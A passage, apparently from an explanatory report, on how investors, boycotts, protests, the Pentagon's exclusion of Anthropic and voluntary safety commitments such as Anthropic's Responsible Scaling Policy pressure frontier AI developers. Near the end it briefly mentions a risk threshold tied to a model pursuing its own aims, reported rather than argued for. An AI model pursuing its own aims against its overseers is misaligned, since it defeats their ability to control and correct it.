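Support for proposals can also grow over time, but investors who adopted a cause when it was popular can drop it again. About 20 per cent of environmental and social proposals at American companies won a majority in the first half of 2021, up from 3 per cent in 2016. In 2026, however, Alphabet's climate proposal won 7.33 per cent of the vote, or an estimated 22.6 per cent without the Class B shares, even though it linked climate goals to the electricity that data centres use.

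### What selling does to a company's costs

Divestment is supposed to hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for giving it money. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 a year per share and will pay $100 for one, a return of 10 per cent. If divestment lowers the price to $99, the same earnings give a new buyer about 10.1 per cent. The company should then abandon projects that would earn between 10 and 10.1 per cent, but still go ahead with more profitable ones. This would make little difference to a developer that expects its next model to double its revenue.

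Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021) tested whether divestment has even this much effect. They examined companies that joined or left a leading index of socially responsible American shares, because funds that follow the index must then buy or sell those companies' shares. Broccardo and colleagues report that the companies' value did not detectably change. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that divestment raises the cost of capital too little to affect what companies decide to build.

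The size of the effect, they explained, depends on how much of the market's money divesting investors hold, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. AI companies are unusually large. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* places Anthropic among the 15 most valuable listed companies in the world. If many investors avoided all the companies building frontier AI, other investors would have to put a much larger part of their savings into those companies, and would want a higher return for the risk. Divestment might then matter more than it does for tobacco or weapons companies. But few investors are willing to avoid so much of the market, and index investors have already agreed to own all of it.

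South Africa is the usual example of successful divestment. Universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business there to protest apartheid, the government's system of racial segregation. A 1999 study by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found no effect on the share prices of South African companies, Broccardo and colleagues report. Other investors probably bought the shares that the protesters sold, as the model predicts.

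Divestment may still have helped to end apartheid in ways that share prices don't show. Each university or church that joined made news and gave its members a reason to think about the issue. Selling also gets more publicity than voting, according to Broccardo and colleagues. Journalists cover a shareholder vote at most twice, when a company announces it and when it counts the ballots, but they can report on a divestment campaign whenever someone well known joins. Public opinion can then influence governments, which have powers that investors lack. Selling for this reason works only if the seller announces the sale and explains it.

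An investor who sells also gives up influence, much as an employee who resigns does. A pension fund that has sold its shares can't file a proposal, and managers no longer have to answer its letters. But the fund loses very little influence by selling if the company's founders hold most of the votes.

### Refusing new money

When an investor sells listed shares, another investor pays for them, and the company's cash doesn't change. The sale affects managers only if it lowers the share price. They can then raise less money by issuing new shares, and the shares they use to pay staff are worth less.

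An investor who declines to join a funding round withholds money that the company would have received directly. The company must find it elsewhere, accept worse terms or do less. A private company also has fewer potential investors than a listed one, and some of them may hesitate if a respected investor has just refused. According to a review that Broccardo and colleagues cite, divestment has little or no lasting effect on the price of listed shares, but avoiding other kinds of assets can affect their value and the cost of capital.

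In July 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks did the same, and by early September the government had frozen repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Chase acted mainly because political unrest had made the loans risky. But the refusal to lend caused a financial crisis within weeks, while years of share sales had had no visible effect on share prices.

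Investors have the most influence over an AI developer when the company is small. Anthropic's first funders were hard to replace, but in May 2026 it raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion, and one investor's refusal would have made almost no difference. OpenAI, which is still private, will probably find plenty of willing investors too, but those it wants most could still make their money conditional on specific terms, such as a contract that lets outside evaluators publish without the company's approval. Once the shares trade publicly, buyers can't negotiate such terms.

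Lenders to the companies that supply computing power may have more influence than buyers of Anthropic's shares. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that some of Anthropic's suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build capacity. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that if this finance became unavailable or more expensive, suppliers might deliver capacity late, raise its price or not provide it at all. Banks already worry about how much these companies have borrowed. A lender that refused to lend to them on safety grounds would be adding to an existing commercial reason for caution, as Chase's critics did in 1985.

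### How Anthropic's offering sold

Anthropic raised new funding through a public sale of shares when it listed in November 2026. Most of the money from the offering on 18 November went to the company, and a small part went to its founders. People who bought shares on the stock exchange from the next day onward paid other investors. Anyone hoping to withhold money from the company therefore had to decline to buy in the offering.

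Several people and groups called for Anthropic's IPO to be delayed or for investors to be cautious. On 15 October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees pension funds for the city's workers, wrote to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to address concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development before going public, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. On 21 October, SOC Investment Group asked three of the banks handling the sale, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone it. On 10 November, SOC urged pension funds to be careful about buying. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC had given similar advice before SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, because it thought shareholders there would struggle to hold managers to account. The MisAnthropic statement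 followed on 18 November.

These requests were weaker than a boycott. Levine and SOC Investment Group asked for delay or caution, and the MisAnthropic statement criticised the company without telling investors not to buy its shares. Nobody announced that a large group of investors would refuse to invest until Anthropic met a particular demand.

Levine also had little to threaten Anthropic with. The city's funds held about $330 billion, of which only $7 million was in Anthropic. They also track the Russell 3000 index, which was due to include the company. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* quotes a spokesperson for Levine's office saying that the funds would then "automatically become long-term investors". Anthropic could therefore ignore the letter and still expect the funds to buy its shares. To make a credible threat, Levine would have needed the funds'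 trustees to agree beforehand to leave Anthropic out of their index holdings.

Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and investors ordered nearly seven times that number. It raised the price to $83 and the number of shares to 980 million. The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more. The final total was 1.127 billion shares, sold for about $93.5 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this.

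Orders for seven times 825 million shares were about five times what Anthropic finally sold, so a boycott would have had to remove about four-fifths of them before the company ran short of buyers. The true margin was probably smaller, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want, and some may have dropped out when the price rose. Even so, the boycott would have needed to include most of the world's large fund managers.

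A smaller boycott might have lowered the price without stopping the sale. Each 1 per cent off the price would have cost Anthropic about $900 million, only a thousandth of its spending commitments. In early October the company was reportedly considering a valuation of around $2 trillion, but it listed at about $1.5 trillion. In the meantime, technology shares had fallen, investors were worried about the cost of computing, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had suddenly resigned. These are more likely explanations for the lower valuation than the safety campaign, whose best-known statement appeared on the day that Anthropic set its price.

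## Boycotting products and refusing contracts

A customer who cancels a subscription directly reduces a developer's revenue, while an investor who sells listed shares does not. But research on consumer boycotts suggests that when companies give in, lost sales are seldom the reason.

### Which boycotted companies give way

The sociologist Brayden King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined why some publicly traded companies conceded to boycotts and others did not. He studied boycotts that five large American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 (about 37 per cent) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

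Press coverage mattered most. Companies were more likely to concede when newspapers covered the boycott heavily, especially companies whose reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference. King explains in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that a typical boycott hardly affects revenue, because many people keep buying from companies they denounce and others were never customers. Animal-rights activists who boycott KFC, for instance, probably bought little fried chicken before.

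Bad publicity can also lower a company's share price. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured this for 133 boycotts. He estimated how each company's shares had moved with the market over the previous 239 days, then compared their actual return with the return this pattern predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily gain when the market does not move, and *b* is how strongly the share follows the market. If *a* is 0.02 per cent, *b* is 1.2 and the market rises by 1 per cent, the share should rise by 1.22 per cent. If it rises by only 0.72 per cent, the abnormal return is −0.5 per cent. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports an average fall of half a per cent at the announcement and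 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage after that.

Half a per cent of Anthropic's value at its listing is about $7.5 billion, far more than a boycott of subscriptions is likely to cost it. But nobody knows whether the average from those years applies to a company of that size. King found that larger companies' shares fell further, while companies with plenty of spare resources suffered less. The leading AI developers have both size and spare resources.

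These studies probably make boycotts look more effective than they are. King could include only boycotts that a national newspaper had covered, and the rest probably achieved less. A company that has plainly done wrong may also attract more coverage and be readier to concede, so coverage may not be the only reason it concedes. Some concessions were also small, such as withdrawing an advertisement, which costs much less than delaying a model. Toyota did this in 2001 with an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition said reinforced racial stereotypes, and it also promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses.

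Companies can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that the targets publicised more of their good works afterwards, particularly when the boycott got a lot of press. An AI developer could answer a boycott by announcing a research grant unrelated to the complaint.

### The Pentagon's demand

The best-known boycott of a frontier developer grew rapidly after a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon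 demanded that Anthropic drop both limits and accept any lawful use.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to remove Anthropic's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force it to remove the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent mass surveillance. He thought current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle.

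The next day, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and its limits mostly referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI argued that its practical safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's because it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep control of their safety features and involve staff with security clearances. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and opposed the threatened label for Anthropic.

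| Use | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's contract, 27 February | OpenAI's contract after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law understands it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, until they are reliable and properly overseen | AI may not direct them where law or policy requires human control | The same |

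The Pentagon could still get a frontier model after Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI was ready to supply one. The refusal's main effect was to show the public what the Pentagon wanted and which limits OpenAI had not obtained.

### The growth of QuitGPT

Dozens of young, left-leaning activists started the QuitGPT campaign in late January, about a month before OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* describes their original complaints. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had together given $25 million to a political fund supporting Trump, and the US immigration enforcement agency was using a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. The deal gave many more people a reason to join.

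*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that the number of people in the US who removed the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February. Those who left could still be a small share of users. For example, if one in 1,000 removed the app on the Friday, about four in 1,000 did so on the Saturday. Futurism's *Humongous Numbers of People Are Uninstalling ChatGPT as Anti-OpenAI Sentiment Surges* reports that downloads of Claude rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and a further 51 per cent on the Saturday, and passed ChatGPT's in the US for the first time.

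The campaign's own figures are harder to interpret. In mid-February it said 17,000 people had signed up on its website. It soon claimed 700,000 pledges, which Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* says nobody could independently verify. By early March the campaign's counter had reached 2.5 million. The counter records actions, which include cancelling a subscription, pledging to stop using ChatGPT and sharing the campaign's posts. Someone who shares a post may never have paid for ChatGPT or may still use it. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* nevertheless described the figure as 2.5 million people getting rid of ChatGPT.

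ChatGPT kept growing, and by June its app had reached a billion monthly users faster than any other app (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its market share fell below half for the first time that month (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026), but the boycott was probably not the main reason. Many consumers were choosing Gemini, which people who objected to OpenAI's military work had little reason to prefer, because Google had made its own Pentagon deal in April.

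Nobody appears to have published data on whether the people who quit in February came back. BGR found some who had cancelled but said they might return. In June, the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

Other political campaigns about products have affected sales only briefly. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes research by Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu on the food company Goya, whose chief executive praised Trump in 2020. Opponents called for a boycott, but supporters responded with a "buycott", deliberately buying enough to raise sales by 22 per cent. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

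### What OpenAI changed

On 2 March, three days after reaching the deal, OpenAI announced that it and the Pentagon had agreed on new wording. Mills reported that the original contract had restricted surveillance using "private information", which left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. The new wording also forbids using purchased personal data for deliberate surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Altman told staff that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

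OpenAI conceded more than most boycotted companies do, because it changed a contract and addressed the complaint itself. But Mills reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording. The wording covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the government might argue that it permits collecting Americans' data while looking for foreigners. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled explanations had raised further doubts about how far it would go along with the government. Outsiders can't easily check compliance on classified networks. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, since it kept the deal.

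The boycott was only part of the reason OpenAI changed the contract. The Decoder mentions public criticism from OpenAI employees alongside the cancellations, and some of those employees had just signed the joint letter with Google staff. The new wording on purchased data closely matches the objection Amodei had published four days earlier. It doesn't address Brockman's donations or the immigration agency's screening tool, the reasons the activists started QuitGPT. Amodei and others who criticised the contract's wording therefore probably influenced what OpenAI changed, while angry employees and customers made it act quickly.

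Lost revenue can hardly explain the change, because three days of cancellations would barely have reduced OpenAI's income. The episode fits King's finding that publicity matters more than lost sales. A boycott attracts attention and managers take it seriously when the company is famous and its reputation is already under attack, as was the case with OpenAI.

### What the cancellations could cost

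ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in March, according to Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* OpenAI was taking in revenue at a rate of more than $20 billion a year in late 2025 and was aiming for about $30 billion in 2026. Even if each of the 2.5 million actions on QuitGPT's counter were a different user leaving, the campaign would have removed only about 0.3 per cent of weekly users.

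The lost revenue depends on how many of the boycotters were paying. The table gives the loss if each subscriber paid $20 a month and stayed away for a year.

| Assumption about the 2.5 million | Subscribers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All were subscribers | 2.5 million | $600 million | 2% |
| One in ten was | 250,000 | $60 million | 0.2% |
| The same proportion as among all ChatGPT users | about 139,000 | $33 million | 0.1% |

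OpenAI would lose a tenth of its revenue if 12.5 million subscribers, a quarter of the total, left. A smaller boycott could still have made doing business with the Pentagon unattractive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) puts the maximum value of the one-year contract that OpenAI won in June 2025 at $200 million. About 833,000 subscribers pay that much in a year. But OpenAI may have accepted the Pentagon's terms in the hope of much larger contracts later, as Google's managers did with Project Maven.

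Alberto writes that most of the people who left had free accounts. A free user uses OpenAI's computing power and brings in money only by seeing advertisements or subscribing later. Suppose each free user costs the company $1 a month more than advertisers pay. If 250,000 subscribers and 2.25 million free users left, OpenAI would lose $5 million a month in subscriptions but save $2.25 million on the free users, plus whatever it had spent serving the subscribers. If computing power is scarce, it could use the freed capacity to serve business customers or train its next model.

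Free users matter to OpenAI in the longer run because some become subscribers, and a large audience helps the company attract advertisers and investors. A boycott that kept free users away for years could therefore damage the company, even if it saved OpenAI money in the first month.

### Switching to another frontier developer

QuitGPT encouraged people to move to Claude or Gemini. A customer who switches a $20 monthly subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic reduces OpenAI's revenue but not the combined revenue of frontier developers. The number of people paying for Claude more than doubled between the start of 2026 and early March, according to Alberto, though Anthropic's products were also growing for other reasons.

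Whether this counts as success depends on what the customer wants. Switching makes sense for someone who wants developers to refuse certain military work, because it rewards the company that refused. It could also encourage the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. OpenAI tightened its contract, although it did not adopt Anthropic's limits in full. But for someone who wants to slow AI development, switching achieves almost nothing, since Anthropic is also racing to build more capable models.

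Some people who switched may also have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Amodei objected to two uses and offered to keep supplying Claude for other military work. Futurism mentions reports that the US military had used Claude to help select targets for missile strikes in Iran.

A boycott of every developer would avoid this problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned. Marcus (2026) argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the companies admit to doing something dangerous without the public's consent and have no serious plan for managing the risks. He does not worry much about human extinction, so people can accept his case without sharing Coxon's worst fears.

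Such a boycott is much harder to join. Alberto quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, who thinks successful boycotts have a narrow target and good alternatives. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude takes a few minutes, but giving up generative AI could mean refusing a tool that an employer expects people to use. Campaigners who want to slow the whole industry therefore have to ask for a bigger sacrifice, and will probably recruit fewer people. No developer is known to have changed its conduct in response to Marcus's call.

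### Hunger strikes and occupied offices

People who don't buy anything from a developer can still try to embarrass it. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office. The London strikers wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers did too. The strikes attracted press coverage, but neither company agreed to the demands.

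A year later, Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, but only after the Hugging Face break-in and the other chief executives' statements. The hunger strikes may have made the idea more familiar, but there is no sign they changed his mind.

In August 2026 about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). They won coverage but no known concession. King's later study found that demonstrations brought boycotts more press attention but did not directly affect share prices. Protesters with a modest, specific demand can use that attention better, because journalists can ask the company whether it will agree. Protesters may also affect how managers treat more moderate critics, for better or worse.

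### Businesses and public bodies as customers

A developer can lose as much revenue when one large customer leaves as it would from a successful consumer boycott. Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 each brought in about $550 million, as much as 2.3 million people paying $20 a month for a year. OpenAI relies more on consumers. If its 50 million subscribers all paid $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year, two-fifths of its revenue target for 2026.

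Large customers can also negotiate. A household has to accept a developer's standard terms or go elsewhere, but a bank or government department may be able to put conditions in its contract. It could ask to see the results of safety tests, require prompt notice of serious incidents, or reserve the right to end the contract if the developer breaks its own safety framework. The best time to negotiate these conditions is before signing, when the developer still wants the sale.

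People with little money can have more effect through an organisation they belong to. A lecturer who cancels a personal subscription costs OpenAI $240 a year. If she persuades her university not to renew 20,000 accounts at $5 a month, OpenAI loses $1.2 million a year. But organisations often build their software around one model, and their purchasing staff may care mostly about price and performance. No large business is publicly known to have dropped a frontier developer because of how that developer tests or releases its models.

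### The government's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, which wanted to keep restrictions on its models. Unlike an ordinary customer, the Pentagon could also make other companies join its boycott. On 3 March Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

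Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation made under one of these laws, which applies only to risks from an "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

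Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fitted that description even if Anthropic had no bad intent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges also accepted that Claude might fail to act as expected in a critical defence system. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now accept the Defense Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

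The California ruling does not cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld, so defence contractors must still comply with it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider the case. The government urged them to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

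The exclusion has not made Anthropic give up its two limits. The $200 million contract was small beside the company's revenue, which was running at about $20 billion a year by early March, and the publicity brought it new customers. The total loss is larger than the contract because defence contractors can't use Claude in defence work either, but Anthropic could evidently absorb it.

The government got much of what it wanted from other companies. By May, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia and Amazon had joined OpenAI in agreeing to supply AI for classified military networks, BGR reports. Some of them would probably have signed anyway, since military contracts are valuable and several already had others. But they had also seen what happened to Anthropic. The September ruling makes refusal even riskier, because developers now know that the Pentagon can exclude them from defence work for training a model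 to refuse certain military tasks.

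## Checking whether a developer keeps its promises

Frontier developers often respond to pressure by making a promise. After the Maven protests, Google promised not to build AI weapons. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. These public promises are voluntary commitments, which no law requires the company to make or keep. Employees, customers and campaigners therefore usually have to check for themselves whether the company did what it said.

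### What makes a promise checkable

A company that promises to take safety seriously can hardly break its word, because nobody can name an act that would break it. A promise that outsiders can check has six parts:

1. A specific act. A company either tests a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons or it doesn't.
2. A date. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. By the middle of May anyone could see that it was late. It came out in August.
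3. A stated trigger, if the promise applies only in some circumstances. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the safety documentation, and explained that the release was experimental. Whether Google had broken its promise to report on new models depended on whether an experimental release counted.
4. Published evidence, such as test results that other researchers can examine.
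5. An outside verifier, who can see what the company left out of the published evidence.
6. A rule for changing the promise, which settles who must approve a change and how much notice the public gets. A company that can rewrite a promise overnight never has to break it.

A promise with all six parts may still carry no penalty for breaking it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that someone can observe the company's conduct, make the company justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. The six parts help mainly with observation. When a company breaks a voluntary commitment, the consequences have to come from staff who resign, customers who leave or governments that legislate.

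### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI did not sign. The signatories agreed to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-made audio and images, publish reports on their models, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

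Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had published about the eight commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

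The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
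| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every danger the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports are too low to produce that average.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Eleven companies scored zero. Some of these zeros matter little, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to steal. But Meta, which does develop models, also scored zero.

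### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which can make their conduct look better or worse than it is. They counted only what companies had deliberately published, although the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for it. OpenAI, on the other hand, got the point for advancing safety research in the year it dissolved its Superalignment team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised, but this could not affect the score because the researchers excluded journalism and leaks.

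The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Companies agreed, for instance, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", without defining what that required. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, compared with the 50 per cent expected if each had said yes at random about half the time. Wang and colleagues gave companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

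Companies whose models produce no audio or images also automatically received all four points for labelling them. A company that scored 11 of the 30 points, including these four, would get 37 per cent, even though it had earned only 7 of the 26 points that applied to it, or 27 per cent.

The scores also can't show what companies would have done if they had promised nothing. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they might have done so anyway because they also advertise their models this way. Measuring a promise's effect requires comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. If signatories' scores rose from 40 to 55 per cent after they signed, while the other companies' scores rose from 35 to 45, the promise might account for five of the 15 points. Such a comparison would be hard to make here because most of the leading American developers signed.

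Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report that explains what they did to meet it and what they changed. Campaigners could ask for such a report as part of any promise they win.

### The Seoul commitments and later gradings

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including several Asian developers that had not signed the White House commitments, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each also promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies choose these levels themselves, so an outsider can check whether a framework exists much more easily than whether the company would stop developing or deploying a model.

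Some companies did not even publish a framework on time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the original 16 were about a year late. The published frameworks were often thin. In 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and they scored between 8 and 35 per cent.

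The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, publishes a broader index. A panel of outside experts grades companies using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In July 2025, Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems at least as capable as people.

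OpenAI could score 83 per cent on one measure and get a C on another within a year because Wang and colleagues checked whether it had published evidence of keeping fairly undemanding promises, while the institute's experts judged whether its precautions were good enough. The grades depend partly on those experts' standards, and other experts would disagree. The individual items are more useful to campaigners than the ranking, because campaigners can ask the company about a missing security programme or an unpublished test.

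### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was a much more precise promise than any of the White House commitments. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed the safeguards each level needed. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level two. A level-three model would make catastrophic misuse substantially easier or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own.

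Anthropic promised to test a model during training whenever its effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger point, so that the model could not pass that point between tests. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready when a warning came, Anthropic would stop training, or in its words "commit to pause the scaling", and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, calls this commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

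This promise had most of the six parts, including an act, a trigger, a timetable for tests and a rule that the board must approve changes. Its main weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself.

Anthropic first loosened the policy in October 2024. In its public history of the changes, the company admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). Few companies publish such small lapses. But Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse.

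In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level-three security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model weights. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level-three safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay published that day, shows how some observers saw the company's conduct. The company had recorded the change in its public log, but people who relied on the old standard had little time to object before the launch.

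Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define level four by the time it reached level three. It kept this promise only in part. In March 2025 it described two abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but according to Williams and Freund it never clearly defined those safeguards.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, though it admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy, removing that threshold and keeping only a higher one.

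The rewritten policy also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if other developers didn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May 2025 version, opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company explained that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing level-three safeguards and added regular Risk Reports on the danger from all its models, along with a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

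### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also argued that tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show clearly when a model became dangerous, so a pause might not have persuaded anyone else. It added that no single company could achieve some of the planned security, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state attackers was not yet possible.

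Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal interest in defending the company. But his account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is unusually frank. He writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He also accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although the policy always allowed for revision.

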